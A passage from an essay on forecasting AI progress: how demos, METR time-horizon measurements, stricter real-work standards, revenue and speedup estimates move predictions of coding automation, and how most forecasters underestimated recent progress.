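Cotra, who now works at METR, is the clearest case after Willison. In mid-January she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By March she expected more than 100 hours. Her main reason was METR's result for Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. She also cited an AI-built browser, a C compiler and the port of a large game, and said agents had done better on these than a naive reading of their measured horizons would suggest. She doesn't separate the effect of the demos from that of the measurements.

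Tom Adamczewski, who develops the MirrorCode benchmark, said on Epoch AI's podcast that Anthropic's C compiler and MirrorCode's results had both changed his views. The idea that AI could rebuild the largest software projects ever made still seemed almost crazy to him, but he was now "very uncertain" that it couldn't.

General impressions can also affect quantitative forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a model to predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One input is the 80% time horizon that AI would need by then. Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of this input from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", rather than in response to any particular demo.

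The evidence is even weaker for the public. Truell's post about FastRender drew millions of views, but the view count doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers could learn more by asking people for forecasts, showing half of them a demo video and the other half the same video with an outsider's test results, and then asking both groups again.

### What a stricter standard does to a date

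METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the results. Most jobs are messier, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A forecaster can allow for this by assuming that a stricter standard cuts the length of task an agent can handle by some factor *k*. The agent then needs log₂(*k*) extra doublings to reach the same length, so

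delay = d × log₂(k)

where *d* is the doubling time. If *k* is 4 and *d* is four months, the milestone slips by eight months.

| Factor *k* | Extra doublings | Delay if the horizon doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 months |
| 2.3 (the possible error in human times) | 1.2 | 5 months |
| 4 | 2 | 8 months |
| 33 | 5 | 20 months |

The same calculation applies in reverse to Kokotajlo's revision, which cuts the required horizon by a factor of three. That removes about 1.6 doublings and, at his four-month doubling time, brings the milestone forward by roughly six months.

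The last row of the table comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares METR-style horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the horizon predicted from a model's benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as the one Google observed. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

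Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. If 15% of the requests in a company's records are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison. The results for longer tasks fit this explanation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. On METR's curve with *b* = 1, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would complete only about 21% of three-hour tasks. If both figures describe similar agents, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and many of the failures on short tasks have a cause other than length. The gap measured at a 50% horizon would then be much smaller than Naam's.

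The formula also assumes that performance improves at the same rate under both standards. Suppose horizons double every four months on benchmarks but every six months in real work, *k* is 4, and the milestone is 16 times the current benchmark horizon. The benchmark horizon reaches the milestone in 16 months. The real-work horizon needs six doublings, which take 36 months, so the delay is 20 months. The initial gap alone would cause a delay of 8 months, and the slower growth in real work adds the other 12.

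METR's study of maintainers' reviews gives weak evidence that the rates differ. The share of patches that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from about −1 to 20. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than test scores. Changes in percentages also don't convert directly into doubling times. Naam argues that the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmarks would predict, but that is one company over a few months.

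### Looking beyond benchmarks

Some forecasters now use other evidence besides time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows what time horizon would show that AI had automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the uplift minus one is 0.5. Two doublings raise it to 2, which means the engineers work three times as fast.

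They also use AI companies' revenue. Customers who pay for an agent month after month have usually found it useful, so it is harder to earn revenue with a facade than to get views on a video. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many businesses have heard of the product.

In November 2026, a measurement of this kind changed forecasts more than any of the demos had. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named METR's report as the biggest single reason they now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

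Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the report's most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check it, just as they cannot check an unreleased demo. An independent evaluator did see the evidence, and none is known to have done the same for Google's operating system. Even so, the range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with very different futures.

### Dismissing progress too soon

People can also go wrong by treating a failed demo as a limit on what agents can do. Anyone who concluded from FastRender's 34 errors that agents could not produce a browser was out of date within days. On ProgramBench, the share of programs that agents had almost completely rebuilt rose from 3% in May 2026 to about 70% in October.

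A failed demo is good evidence about the program it shows, but it should change forecasts about next year's programs only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that agents will build working browsers within a year. Early attempts usually fail either way, so perhaps 80% fail if agents will succeed within the year and 95% fail if they won't. One failure should then lower the forecast only from 50% to 46%. The forecast may need to fall even less if the maker explains the failure and it looks easy to fix.

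Forecasters with no particular demo in mind have made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
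| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | The median AI researcher expected about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most, but still much too low. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. If demos had made most forecasters credulous, their forecasts would probably have been too high. But many of these forecasts were made before the demos of 2026, so they are little evidence of how people reacted to those demos.

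Todd attributes part of his error to assuming that progress would fall back toward its slower pre-2024 rate. He also misread low scores. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can look stuck near zero while models improve steadily.

Not every forecast was too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most forecasters and the public expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd says they were right.

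### Early signals and their limits

Demos can reveal an ability before any benchmark measures it. Adamczewski designed MirrorCode to be very hard, but models had solved many of its early tasks before its release. In March, the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, but the demos Cotra cited suggested to her that agents could already handle more than 100 hours of human work if the task was extremely well specified. The near-perfect rebuild of gotree on MirrorCode later supported her view.

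Cotra also gives a reason to expect such results to extend to larger projects. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller tasks. Agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore manage projects of any size by dividing them up. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

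The main reason to discount demos is that the best-known ones involve tasks unusually well suited to agents. Browsers and compilers have detailed standards, large test suites and open-source examples, so an agent can tell when it is wrong. Most work offers much less feedback. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that agents' ability can vary widely even within one company. Agents there succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, as Udinmwen reports, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

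People have also misjudged the consequences of success on well-defined problems. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer difficult graduate-level science questions to change the economy far more than it did. His colleague Greg Burnham replies that a benchmark only showed that models could do tasks like those in it, and that people should not have expected more.

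A demo that outsiders have checked is strong evidence that agents can do similar, well-specified tasks under good conditions, and such abilities have tended to spread faster than most forecasters expected. Such a demo is much weaker evidence that agents can do jobs where someone must first decide what the software should do.

Forecasters can keep these claims separate by fixing the standard before they see the next demo. "A production-grade browser by 2029" is open to interpretation. A better question, which a video could not settle either way, is whether a team of at most ten people will have released, by the end of 2029, a browser that runs JavaScript, passes 95% of a named conformance suite, opens 100 named websites and has passed an outside security review.
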